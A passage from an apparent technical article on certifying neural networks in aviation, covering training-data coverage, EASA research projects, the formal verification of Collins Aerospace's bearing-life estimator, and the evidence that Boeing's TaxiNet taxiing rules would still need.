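For example, if a car is required to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, its training data would have to include people crossing away from crosswalks, by day and by night, some of them pushing bicycles. An inspector can count those pictures far more easily than she can check a formula over pixels. But she can check only for the categories that somebody thought to list, and a network may fail on a category even if its training data include it.

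Property mining could help check such data. For example, a tool applied to labelled street scenes might report that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. That rule would be false as a requirement, but it would show that the data lack scenes of pedestrians crossing elsewhere, much as Daikon's rule about empty items revealed a gap in the tests of a stack.

EASA has also studied data as evidence, setting up the MLEAP research project with Airbus Protect and two other partners to examine whether data are representative, how well networks generalise, and how robust they are. The results feed into EASA's proposed rules.

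### A bearing estimator at Collins Aerospace

The most concrete example of formal methods in this setting is ForMuLA, a joint project by EASA and Collins Aerospace that ended in 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates, and the network does not control the aircraft.

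The properties came from what engineers require of such an estimator. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) of Collins turned these requirements into formulas. One kind is stability, which corresponds to local robustness for a network that outputs a number. If x is a set of measurements, x′ a slightly altered version and N(x) the estimated life, then

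|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ ε

for some permitted difference ε. Another kind is monotonicity. A bearing doesn't repair itself, so the estimate should not rise when a sign of wear gets steadily worse.

The team wanted these properties to hold for all inputs, but they checked them only around the points in a test dataset to keep verification manageable. They combined abstract interpretation, which calculates a set containing every output the network could produce for inputs in a region, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

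Collins also supplied a benchmark from this work to the verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the robustness tests change between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5 to 40 per cent, and the monotonicity tests use shifts of 5 to 20 per cent.

Kirov and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether enough of these local proofs would together establish the original requirement. The same gap appeared with robustness around labelled pictures.

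A network can also satisfy both properties while making consistent errors. If it overestimates the life of every bearing by 100 hours, its estimates can still be stable and fall steadily with wear, but mechanics will replace each bearing too late. A network that returns 500 hours for every bearing satisfies both properties too. Comparing the estimates with the recorded lives of real bearings would expose both faults.

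In the announcement of the project's report, EASA describes some formal methods as an efficient means of compliance with objectives in its concept paper. Its project summary adds that the report does not recommend any particular method or tool, and that the methods need further development before they can handle larger networks. The project supports using proofs of stability as evidence, at least for a network of this kind, but it does not test whether a regulator would accept a property mined from the network itself.

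Cofer includes such properties in a list of tools for assurance and describes them as patterns of neuron decisions that imply "certain desirable output properties". Someone has to decide which outputs are desirable before the pattern can serve as evidence.

He also reports a case in which human expectations exposed a fault. Engineers used Marabou to analyse a Boeing network for avoiding other aircraft. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

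### What Boeing's taxiing rules would still need

Păsăreanu and colleagues write that their industry partner uses the taxiing rules "to help elicit DNN [deep neural network] requirements". "Elicit" is suitably modest. The rules give engineers something definite to discuss, but several steps remain before one of them could count as a requirement in certification.

The rule for an aircraft in the right strip and pointing right can already be traced to Boeing's limits on the aircraft's position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network which always satisfies the rules keeps the modelled aircraft within those limits. However, the rule depends on how the controller responds to each estimate, so if Boeing changes the controller, engineers must recalculate the rules and repeat any tests whose results depend on them.

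Boeing would next have to show that the model matches a real aircraft closely enough. The simplest version of the model leaves out gradual drift, so a safety engineer could reasonably reject a rule based on it, even though the calculation is correct.

If Boeing's engineers decided in the hazard assessment that leaving the taxiway could have consequences severe enough to require Level A or B, the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 would not apply to the network.

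The rule also needs a permitted failure rate. As written, it allows no exceptions, but one version of TaxiNet breaks it for about one picture in four. The committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 treats the safety of learned components in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. Somebody would have to work out what threshold keeps the aircraft safe.

Suppose the threshold is one violation in 1,000 pictures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets it, engineers would need about 3,000 independent pictures with no violations. Testing six rules in both bright and dark conditions would take about 36,000 pictures, more than three times the 11,108 in Boeing's set. Every picture would also need a recorded position, and consecutive pictures from the same run would not count as independent.

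Testing would have to provide most of this evidence, since a proof about the camera and network is not feasible. Engineers would have to repeat some of the tests on the computer that goes into the aircraft, because the installed network may not behave exactly like the trained one.

In 2023 Cofer thought that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs might eventually qualify even for Level A, but he excluded networks that take images. He expected complex networks to remain unable to meet the objectives for the time being. He said perception is the hardest function to verify because of size and requirements.
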